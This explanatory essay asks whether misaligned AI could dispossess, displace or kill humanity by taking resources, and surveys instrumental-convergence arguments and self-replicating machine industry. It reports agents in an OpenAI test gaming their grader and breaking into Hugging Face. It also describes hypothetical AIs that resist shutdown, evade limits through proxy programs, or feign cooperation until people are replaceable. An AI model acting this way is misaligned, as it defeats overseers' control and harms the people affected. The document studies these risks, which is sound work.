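# Could machines take the resources people live on? Predation, displacement and dispossession by AI

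## What would it mean for machines to prey on people or dispossess them?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that autonomous machines could destroy or impoverish humanity, even without ill will, by taking the land, energy, raw materials and tolerable climate that people depend on. The best-known statement of this idea is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

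Machines could prey on people or dispossess them in several ways. A machine might break down human bodies for material, seize farmland, buy it, or kill the farmers because they are in its way. These are separate dangers, and evidence about one often has no bearing on another.

### Agents, goals and superintelligence

An AI agent is a program that chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. It acts through whatever tools its operators have connected to it, such as a web browser, a bank account or a robot arm. Its goal is the outcome its choices steer towards, and the word "goal" doesn't imply that the program feels anything. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it and never eases off, but it doesn't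 dislike the pieces it captures.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. This can happen because the makers picked a target that leaves out something they care about. It can also happen because training adjusts a program by scoring its behaviour and does not write aims into it directly, so the program may end up with some other goal that happens to score well. Small-scale cases have already occurred. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at the AI company OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

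A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No company has announced one, although OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that current models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Most of the scenarios below assume a misaligned superintelligence, but some require only many capable machines that can own property.

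### Four routes

Yudkowsky first meant the sentence about atoms literally. It comes from a passage on molecular nanotechnology, imagined machinery that builds things molecule by molecule and can copy itself. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such machinery could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and that people would die unless the AI specifically took the effects on living things into account. A decade later, Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms in a dispute with the economist Bryan Caplan. In the version that Caplan (2016) quotes, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, the paperclips it could have made from you. This version also applies to the resources people need, since leaving a field to feed a person has an opportunity cost too. MIRI now uses the sentence about atoms as a slogan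 for AI taking people's air, sunlight, water and food as well as their bodies.

In the most literal sense, to prey on something is to consume it, as a fox eats a rabbit. Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical AI that burns the biosphere, including people, for the energy stored in it. An AI might also use people's bodies more as material than as fuel. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that values symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the same atoms would make more symmetrical things.

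Machines could also crowd people out of their habitat, even if they had no use for human bodies. Orangutans die when a plantation replaces their forest, though the planters have no use for them. MIRI gives the example of a self-copying industry that grows so fast that its waste products and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Soares adds a more distant example, in which an AI encloses the Sun to collect its light and the Earth freezes.

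The planet could also stay habitable while people become unable to pay to live on it. Working horses were fed because their labour covered the cost, and their numbers fell steeply once cars did the work more cheaply. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains the fullest example involving machines, a story in which robots win legal rights and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, food supplies dwindle, and "fewer and fewer humans can compete for a meal". When some hungry people protest violently, the machines kill them as pests, although nobody in the story sets out to exterminate anyone.

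Those last deaths belong to a separate route, the killing of rivals and obstacles, as when a shepherd shoots a wolf to protect the flock. Soares and MIRI both expect a superintelligence to have a motive of this kind, because people who have built one such system could build another with different goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, thought people were more likely to die in a struggle for power than to be killed by an indifferent AI that wanted the resources. His leading case combines a struggle for power with the taking of resources. If two AI systems are at war, a lead of a few days may decide which of them gets nearly everything, so either might take what people live on to gain those days.

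Of the four, only consumption is predation in the biological sense, in which one organism feeds on another. Economists use the word more broadly. In their models of conflict, a person can live by producing things or by seizing what others produce, and anyone who seizes is a predator, even if the victim is unhurt. A machine that took farms by force would therefore prey on people in the economists' sense, but one that bought them at the market price would not, although the former farmers might end up equally hungry.

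### Extinction, mass death and dispossession

Each of these routes could do more or less damage. Extinction means no one is left alive. Mass death leaves survivors, perhaps a great many. In dispossession, people go on living but lose ownership or use of land, energy, food or capital, and depend on what the machines or their owners allow them. If solar panels displaced crops on a tenth of the world's farmland, the poorest people would suffer first. If they displaced crops on nine tenths, there would be famine almost everywhere.

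Much of the public argument does not distinguish between these outcomes. Critch and Tsimerman define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some researchers, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The difference between killing "all" and "almost all" humans is large, since one per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, close to the population of Germany.

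One commenter under Soares's post gave what they called extremely rough estimates of how many people a takeover by misaligned AI would kill. If a takeover happens, the commenter saw a 50% chance that it kills more than 99% of people and, in that case, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone. That implies a one-in-three chance of extinction and a one-in-six chance that more than 99% of people are killed but some survive. In the remaining half of cases fewer people die, though deaths could still number in the billions. The commenter later judged both mass death and extinction notably less likely than this.

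Dispossession has human precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, describes how European states in the Scramble for Africa divided the continent by bargaining with one another and extracted its labour and resources for their own industries. Colonial rule killed many people and dispossessed far more.

Soares gives the difference little weight. Soares conceded to the critics that a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo may be possible, but said it matters little beside the loss of everything else in the reachable universe. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. That seems right about most people, and it is reason enough to ask which outcome any given scenario leads to.

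### From Butler's servants to Moravec's competitors

*The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, about four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It was a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

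Butler expected machines to be kind masters because they need people to build, feed and repair them, and to turn dead machines into new ones. They therefore "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep". He thought that if humanity vanished, the machines would fare at least as badly as the British would if every other animal in the country died and foreign trade stopped at the same moment.

The protection lasts only as long as machines depend on people, and Butler wavered on how long that would be. In one sentence he wrote that people would always make the new machines. A few lines later he wrote that machines may eventually reproduce by themselves, since people have every interest in bringing this about, though the day looked very remote to him. The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines would treat people kindly. In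 the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler also suggested that people whom machines cared for completely might degenerate, because natural selection would no longer act on them, as Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin recount in *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. Whether dependence protects people is still an open question, and Lo and Zhao recently built a mathematical model to examine it.

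In *Artificial Life*, written for a symposium on the next fifty to a hundred years, Farmer and Belin (1990) described how artificial life might stop depending on people. The examples that already existed, computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms, needed people to create them. Farmer and Belin called this a symbiosis and compared it with the way cars "evolve" when engineers change the blueprints. They worried about the point at which the products would control their own blueprints and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools". Such tools would change quickly because they could redesign their offspring on purpose instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

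Farmer and Belin thought economic and political pressure would push artificial life to human levels of complexity and beyond, and that this "may engender competition with humans". They most feared self-reproducing weapons, because by the time people changed their minds, it might be too late to dismantle them. But they did not think it would clearly be bad for artificial life to succeed humans. They thought the successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures", and that shunning artificial life without deeper thought showed a "shallow anthropocentrism".

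In the book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people should expect to lose a competition with robots. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive meeting superior competitors, giving South America's marsupials as an example, and that in a wholly free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Wired* magazine in 2000 and brought it to a much larger public. Yudkowsky's version, six years later, needed only one machine with one goal and a use for matter, rather than a rival species or a market.

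### Five conditions

A scenario in which machines ruin people by taking resources needs all of the following to hold at once.

1. The machines have a motive to acquire more than they already hold. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share useful subgoals, such as gaining resources.
2. They can do without human labour for their fuel, their repairs and the building of new machines. Butler's comfort rested on the belief that they could not.
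3. Their needs overlap with human needs in fact. Machines that lived on asteroid metal and on sunlight that never reaches the Earth would leave every farm where it is.
4. They have the power to take what they need, by force, by deceit, or through property rights that human courts enforce for them.
5. They have no sufficient reason to spare people, whether from concern for them, from profit in trading with them or from fear of the consequences.

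The routes depend on these conditions to different degrees. An AI that kills people as potential rivals does not need to share their diet or habitat, so the third condition does not apply. Machines that price people out need no weapons, but they need a legal system that lets them own property and keeps protecting it while people starve.

Published arguments often combine several of the conditions in one premise. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, identifies three explicit premises in the book, namely that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The second premise includes a motive, an overlap in needs and the absence of any reason for restraint, each of which needs its own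 evidence. Soares also combined conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking in October 2025, saying that if AIs care nothing for you and turn the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". But the 2023 post explains only why an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them, and in the discussion under it Soares acknowledged that showing an AI would be that indifferent takes a further argument.

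## Why would a machine want the resources people depend on?

Matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a machine could want them without valuing them for their own sake. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, made this argument about advanced AI systems of every design. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that a system will have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

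Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, applies the argument to a chess-playing robot. The robot's goal is to win games, and it takes whatever actions it expects to serve that goal best. It can't win any more games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More space, time, matter and usable energy would all help it win more, and nothing in that goal counts against taking them from somebody else. Omohundro concluded that, without careful design, the robot would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

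This assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently, which Omohundro defended with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove such flaws. Once it has removed them all, it will act as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

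*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would share some subgoals, including survival, better technology and resources. An agent calculating pi would have reason to acquire computers and the energy to run them. Bostrom adds that people might be a threat to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

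Bostrom was less sure than Omohundro that agents will remove their inconsistencies, since an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit them loses little by keeping them. But Bostrom went further on resources, arguing that their usefulness depends on the available technology. People pile up wealth largely for comfort and status, so a machine that wants neither might stop once it had enough hardware to run its own mind. With mature technology, though, it could turn raw matter and energy into faster thinking, backup copies, defences or almost anything else. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build fortifications to protect the planet and computers to work out how best to arrange it. Expansion would also take far less effort, because one successful self-copying space probe could go on to settle a large part of the universe.

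This reasoning applies most clearly to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom accepted that expansion may often not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient ways to gather and use resources, or one that competes with equals.

### An agent with no stake in the place where people live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, drawing on a common pool of resources. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores each region's final state, adds the scores, and always finds the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if all that region's possible states get the same score.

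Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent's optimal plans all take resources from a region it is indifferent to if two conditions hold. The extraction must return at least as much as it uses, and the resources must allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. A plan that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best result available without the extra resources. A plan that includes the extraction can beat that result, and the extraction itself doesn't lower the agent's score because no change in the region affects it.

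In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks a spent cell. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Changing a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, uses one unit of energy. The agent's score is the number of 1s at the end, with some regions weighted more than others.

Suppose an agent can act on two regions of four cells each. People live in the first region, which reads 1101, and the agent gives it no weight. The second region reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth a point. The agent starts with no energy, so it has to burn some cells to flip others. If it left the people's region alone, it would have to burn two cells of the second region to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's cells instead, it can flip all four cells in the second region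 and score 4. No other plan scores as high, so the agent burns the people's entire region, leaving it as XXXX.

An agent that cares only a little about the people's region still burns it. If each 1 there is worth 0.4 points, burning everything scores 4, against 3.8 for burning half of the region and 3.2 for burning none of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extended their theorem to cases like this, showing that extraction remains optimal if the gain elsewhere (here 2 points) exceeds the largest difference that the region's own state could make to the score (here 1.6 points). If each 1 in the people's region is worth 2 points, the agent burns nothing there, but it spends energy changing 1101 to 1111, whether or not the people liked their region as it was.

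How much the agent wants also depends on how much it has left to do. If the second region had started as 1100, the agent would have needed only two units of energy and would have had no use for the people's other two cells. So the claim that a machine would take all of the Earth's resources needs a further premise, that the machine has a very large amount left to do.

Some critics have replied that a powerful machine would ignore the Earth because resources are so abundant in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that an agent able to mine both the asteroids and the Earth will do so unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. That follows if the agent is wholly indifferent to people, but the yield could be so small that even a weak reason to spare them would outweigh it. Their model also assumes that the agent foresees every consequence of its actions and stands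 outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that the model can't show which plans a system of limited intelligence would find.

### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result about options. It uses the standard setting of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some results more than others. The program moves between a fixed set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing a move in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

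Their theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense of the word. Shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way gives a list of versions of that function. One action beats another for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with one room to the left and a junction leading to two rooms on the right. It will stay forever in whichever room it enters, and the rooms carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Going left is best in the two of the six possible orders that put the 3 in the left-hand room, and going right is best in the other four. The same is true for any three different rewards, because the right-hand side has more rooms where the best one might be.

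Being switched off is like being in the single room, because the agent can't leave that state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or move away and still be able to reach thousands of later positions. Turner and colleagues showed that for most reward functions, an agent seeking a high long-run average reward does better by staying alive, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring. Their result covers only optimal agents, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended it to a wide range of other ways of making decisions.

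None of this yet proves that machines will take people's resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but said they did not yet understand formally when seeking power means taking it from someone else. Counting shuffled versions of a reward function also does not give a probability, because developers choose rewards on purpose. If they choose well, the reward may be among the minority that favour going left.

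### From useful to worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that certain things would help an agent with almost any goal, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

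Gallow then asked what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. In this model, the strength of the agent's desire for each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below a common average, and doesn't depend on its desire for any other outcome. In any one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to seize a power station.

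That result shows less than it seems to, because a one-off choice leaves out the main reason for wanting a power station, which is to use the electricity afterwards. Gallow did find a bias in sequences of choices. Suppose an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose among later prizes. If there are ten prizes in all, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will wait nine times out of ten. Gallow also found biases towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping one's present desires.

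But Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose that an agent can either accept a safe life, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more choices later on, so an agent with random desires will often play. The example works because only the dangerous option keeps the game going. In ordinary life, an agent has more choices if it stays alive and has energy, so Gallow's bias and Omohundro's drive would often lead to the same action. How often depends on the choices that real machines will face, and Gallow concluded that we will learn more about the danger from careful empirical work than from armchair reasoning.

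Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts more of the original argument but limits what it can predict. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about, so an agent has more power if it can do everything it could do before and something else besides. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position in this sense. If the extra power widens its range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. More money, energy or computing power comes close to widening the range in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

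Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and it may then be impossible to rank options by how much power they give. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two and leaves each of the others with a one-in-six chance. An agent that finds three outcomes fine and one terrible will take the first option, because the second would leave a one-in-six chance of the terrible outcome. An agent that wants only one of the four will take the second option, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. Nobody can say which option an agent will see as more powerful without knowing how it values the outcomes.

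These difficulties shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because absolute power serves every goal at least as well as any other position does. The argument is therefore most predictive for a single superintelligence that could realistically take over, and much less so for machines with rivals as strong as themselves. It applies better to an AI that dismantles the biosphere, which fits Tarsney's favourable case, than to the robots that outbid farmers for land, which are one group among many competitors.

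Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. An arbitrary goal is unlikely to include human welfare, but developers train systems on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people approve of. If this training works even moderately well, the systems will have some concern for people, and the results about random goals will not apply to them directly.

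### How much would be enough?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support, namely that AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad would find more money useful, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI could likewise be slightly misaligned without being dangerous, for instance if it valued people drinking green tea a little too highly.

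An AI might keep using resources even if its goal had a limit. The standard example of a goal without a limit is making as many paperclips as possible, which is the aim of the AI in Yudkowsky's dispute with Caplan. Bostrom introduced the example in 2003 and later asked what would happen if the goal were to make exactly 32. The AI might make them and then use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification. It could keep checking without end, since each further test would raise its confidence slightly, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so and nothing else served the goal better.

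If the AI placed even a slight negative value on using energy, it would stop checking once another check was worth less than the energy required. An AI that accepted any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success would also have no reason to keep checking. It would not need to take everything, but nothing in its goal would forbid it from doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares were wary of this second remedy because the AI could also meet the threshold by building a powerful new agent and handing it the job.

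Impatience also limits ambition. If an agent counts each day's results at half the value of the previous day's, results thirty days away count for about a billionth of today's, and it won't start a project that takes a month to pay off. In the corridor example, an agent that cared only about its next step would have no reason to prefer the junction. But Bostrom pointed out that impatience need not stop expansion. From today's point of view, the benefits of a probe launched in a hundred million years would count for almost nothing, but so would the resources used to launch it. Impatience rules out projects that are slow to pay off, whatever date they start. A machine that could copy itself in a few days might keep expanding however little it cared about the distant future.

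An agent could also have goals about its own conduct, such as not stealing. Tarsney notes that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might pass it up even where power would help. A random agent is no more likely to have this aversion than a desire for power, but developers can train for it. Omohundro doubted that such an aversion would hold, and suggested in the talk that an AI given a revulsion at changing its own code might build another program to run the changed code for it. Whether that happens depends on what the AI has learned to care about. An AI that only avoids one kind of act could still cause the same loss in another way, but one that doesn't want the victim to lose anything would have no reason to.

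Thorstad takes the behaviour of language models, which learn from human text, as evidence that this second kind of concern is achievable. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is some evidence that a badly worded instruction need not lead to disaster. But describing the right conduct in a conversation is easier than keeping to it during a long task that is scored at the end.

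### What AI agents have taken so far

In small experiments, trained programs have kept gathering things after it stopped being useful. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept cutting as fast as it could in new settings and deforested them. Neither agent had to reason that resources are useful, because training had turned a useful means into a habit. Natural selection among self-copying machines might have a similar effect. Thorstad rightly objects that these were very simple systems, and that a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

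The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. The agents took access that nobody had given them, seemingly as a means to something else, as Omohundro predicted the chess robot would. They came from the same company as GPT-4o, which weakens the reassurance in GPT-4o's answer.

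The break-in supports the claim that AI agents will sometimes break rules to get what a task seems to require, but it is much weaker evidence that they would acquire resources without limit. Once an agent has information about a scoring system, getting the same information again adds nothing. Copying information also leaves the owner with it, whereas a machine that takes farmland leaves less for everyone else. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept collecting computing power or money after it had secured the best possible score. How much agents take may depend heavily on the task, since an agent told to earn as much money as possible has no obvious stopping point, unlike one told to pass a test.

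## Can machines keep themselves going without people?

Samuel Butler argued that machines can't harm the people they depend on without harming themselves. If he is right, even a wholly indifferent AI has a motive to keep some miners, electricians and chip makers fed. But this motive covers only the workers the machines need, who might be a small part of humanity. It has no effect on an AI that misjudges how much it depends on them, or on one that wants a quick result and doesn't value running afterwards. Once machines could do the work themselves, the motive would disappear, and so would one of the pressures that now favour helpful machines.

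### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's factory

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. An old objection held that this was impossible because the machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) recounts how von Neumann's design works. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape's instructions, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second body. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine duplicates it directly, much as a cell duplicates its DNA.

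Von Neumann only sketched this version. He worked out another version rigorously, in which the machine is a pattern on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. His proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but it leaves out the hardest practical problem, which is where the parts come from. Copying is trivial if the parts are complicated enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into another robot that was otherwise finished.

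In a 1980 NASA summer study, a team tried to design a machine that makes its own parts. They imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Its robots would strip-mine the soil, a chemical plant would separate the elements, workshops would turn them into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would produce its own weight in new machinery each year. Nobody has built the factory, and Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design at a conference, said that the 100 tons and the one year were trial values, chosen because they seemed credible.

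The study's most useful idea was closure, the share of its own parts, energy and repairs that a machine system can supply without outside help. NASA divided closure into matter (the right materials), energy (enough power) and information (control of the work). Quantity and speed also matter. A factory that can make every kind of bearing, but only half as many as it wears out, still needs bearings from outside.

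Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for more parts, because the machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds. The factory would need 500 more kinds, then 250, then 125, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each kind required 0.9 new ones, the total would be 10,000. If each required one or more, the total would grow without limit, and the factory could never make all its own parts. NASA pointed out that the total must be finite, since the world's industry already makes all its own machines. But that industry includes people, and NASA conceded in its study that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

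Supplying the last few per cent of a machine's materials can also take far more raw material than supplying the rest. NASA calculated that 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery would supply over 90% of the materials needed. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used 84 elements in the proportions typical of American industry. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, so these figures don't apply here, but a machine industry on Earth would still have to either find scarce elements or redesign its machines to do without them.

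### The last one per cent

Earlier studies had suggested that some space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure. Engineers called the remaining parts "vitamin parts". Freitas and Zachary's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Suppose a better design reached 99%. A 100-ton factory could then make 99 tons of each copy, and people would have to supply the last ton. Suppose also that each factory builds one copy a year, and that people stop all deliveries when the first factory has ten tons of vitamin parts in stock. Building copies uses one ton in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, when the total reaches eight factories. The three tons left are enough for three more copies, so growth stops at eleven factories in the fourth year.

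At 99.9% closure, the same stock would be enough for 100 copies, and growth would stop at 101 factories in the seventh year. Cutting the gap in closure to a tenth would therefore add only three years of growth. The factories would still need spare parts after growth stopped. If vitamin parts lasted ten years on average, eleven factories would wear out 1.1 tons of them a year, and the robots could then keep some factories running only by stripping others.

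Chips are probably the hardest of these parts to make. They account for very little of a factory's weight, but they control nearly every machine in it, so a factory that has everything except chips can't run.

The example also shows how an AI might survive without full closure. If it turned against people, it would need only enough chips to last until it could make its own, and the computers already in the world would be a very large stock. Whether they would last long enough depends on how quickly the AI could learn to run chip plants without the people who run them now.

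### A mind without a body

Blair Fix, a political economist, argued in 2023 on the blog *Economics from the Top Down* that machines are nowhere near being able to keep themselves going without people. Fix asks what an AI would eat for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on a long supply chain, and then on cells that can digest it even if the person knows no biochemistry. Evolution produced such abilities through immense trial and error. Fix calls them "competence without comprehension", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thinks people overrate language and logic because they don't notice everything else that keeps them alive.

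AI systems have none of this competence. People design the systems' "metabolism" and feed them energy, and Fix estimates that without repairs and power, ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best. Fix also doubts that engineers could design a self-sustaining body. Nobody knows how to make robots that repair their own circuits or forage for energy. Fix thinks the most promising approach would be to build an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years, though it would more likely die out. Fix puts the existential risk from AI at "precisely zero" until an AI has a body that can sustain and copy itself, because people can always unplug it.

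Fix is right about individual machines, but machines can reproduce collectively, as an industry. A lathe can't make another lathe unaided, and neither could a person starting from ore. NASA's report called an industrialised nation a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines working together. Engineers built its mines, power stations and factories over about two centuries, without waiting for evolution. In such an industry, one robot can replace another's broken circuit board, so robots don't have to heal.

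The objection still applies to the work people do inside the industry. Much of that work uses the unnoticed skills Fix has in mind, such as threading a cable through a cramped space or hearing that a pump is about to fail. It's hard to say how long engineers will need to reproduce these skills in machines. One of Fix's examples was driving, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

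"Precisely zero" is too low for another reason. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely, and earn money to rent servers that nobody else would know to shut down. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach the Earth only through the internet. This is a good answer to the claim that a program without a body is harmless, but it doesn't show that the program could outlive its victims, because its human allies would still have to run the power stations. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to work peacefully with people while they built the machines that could replace them, so good behaviour during that period would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

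### Robots and the people who make them

The robot industry is still small compared with the amount of physical work people do. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, which would give roughly 64,000 in 2026. But they doubted that the trend was reliable, since most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, the jointed machines that weld and load parts in factories, but output of arms was doubling only about every eight years.

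Robots have helped make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary described a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in late 1980, where robots would make other robots under 100 human supervisors. They expected cheaper robots to increase demand, which would pay for more automation and make robots cheaper still. The eight-year doubling time for robot arms suggests that this feedback loop has been weak so far, but limited demand could explain that just as well as technical obstacles could.

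The final assembly of humanoid robots needs relatively few people. Denain and Rivière calculated that making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's car plant in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the factories, and between 40,000 and 120,000 would run them. Denain and Rivière did not count the people who make the components, mine the metals and generate the electricity.

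The scarcest components are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If the world's entire current output went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Reducers are still much easier to make than chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chip plants and mines are also partly automated, with overhead carriers moving silicon wafers between machines in modern chip plants and driverless trucks hauling ore at some large mines. People still install, adjust and repair most of this equipment, and a machine industry would have to take over those jobs before it could do without people.

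### Robots that grow from robot parts

*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that grow by absorbing parts from their surroundings and from other robots. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, built bar-shaped modules, 28 centimetres long with magnets at both ends, that crawl by stretching and shrinking. Six modules joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the flat shape they formed folded itself into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh module and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a slope. In another test, a robot dropped a module that had lost power and replaced it with a working one.

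People controlled the modules from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. Folding the flat shape into a pyramid also required a ledge and a carefully placed obstacle, which the team adjusted over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls. Wyder and colleagues then ran 2,000 simulations in which the modules received random commands. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of them and the pyramid in none.

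No module made another module. Each contained more than $200 worth of materials, mostly components that anyone can buy, so the robots, like von Neumann's machine, depended on a supply of ready-made parts. The experiments showed that machines can grow and repair themselves by rearranging such parts, which would help any machine industry reuse what it had. They did not bring machines any closer to making the motors, batteries and chips themselves.

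### Copying software

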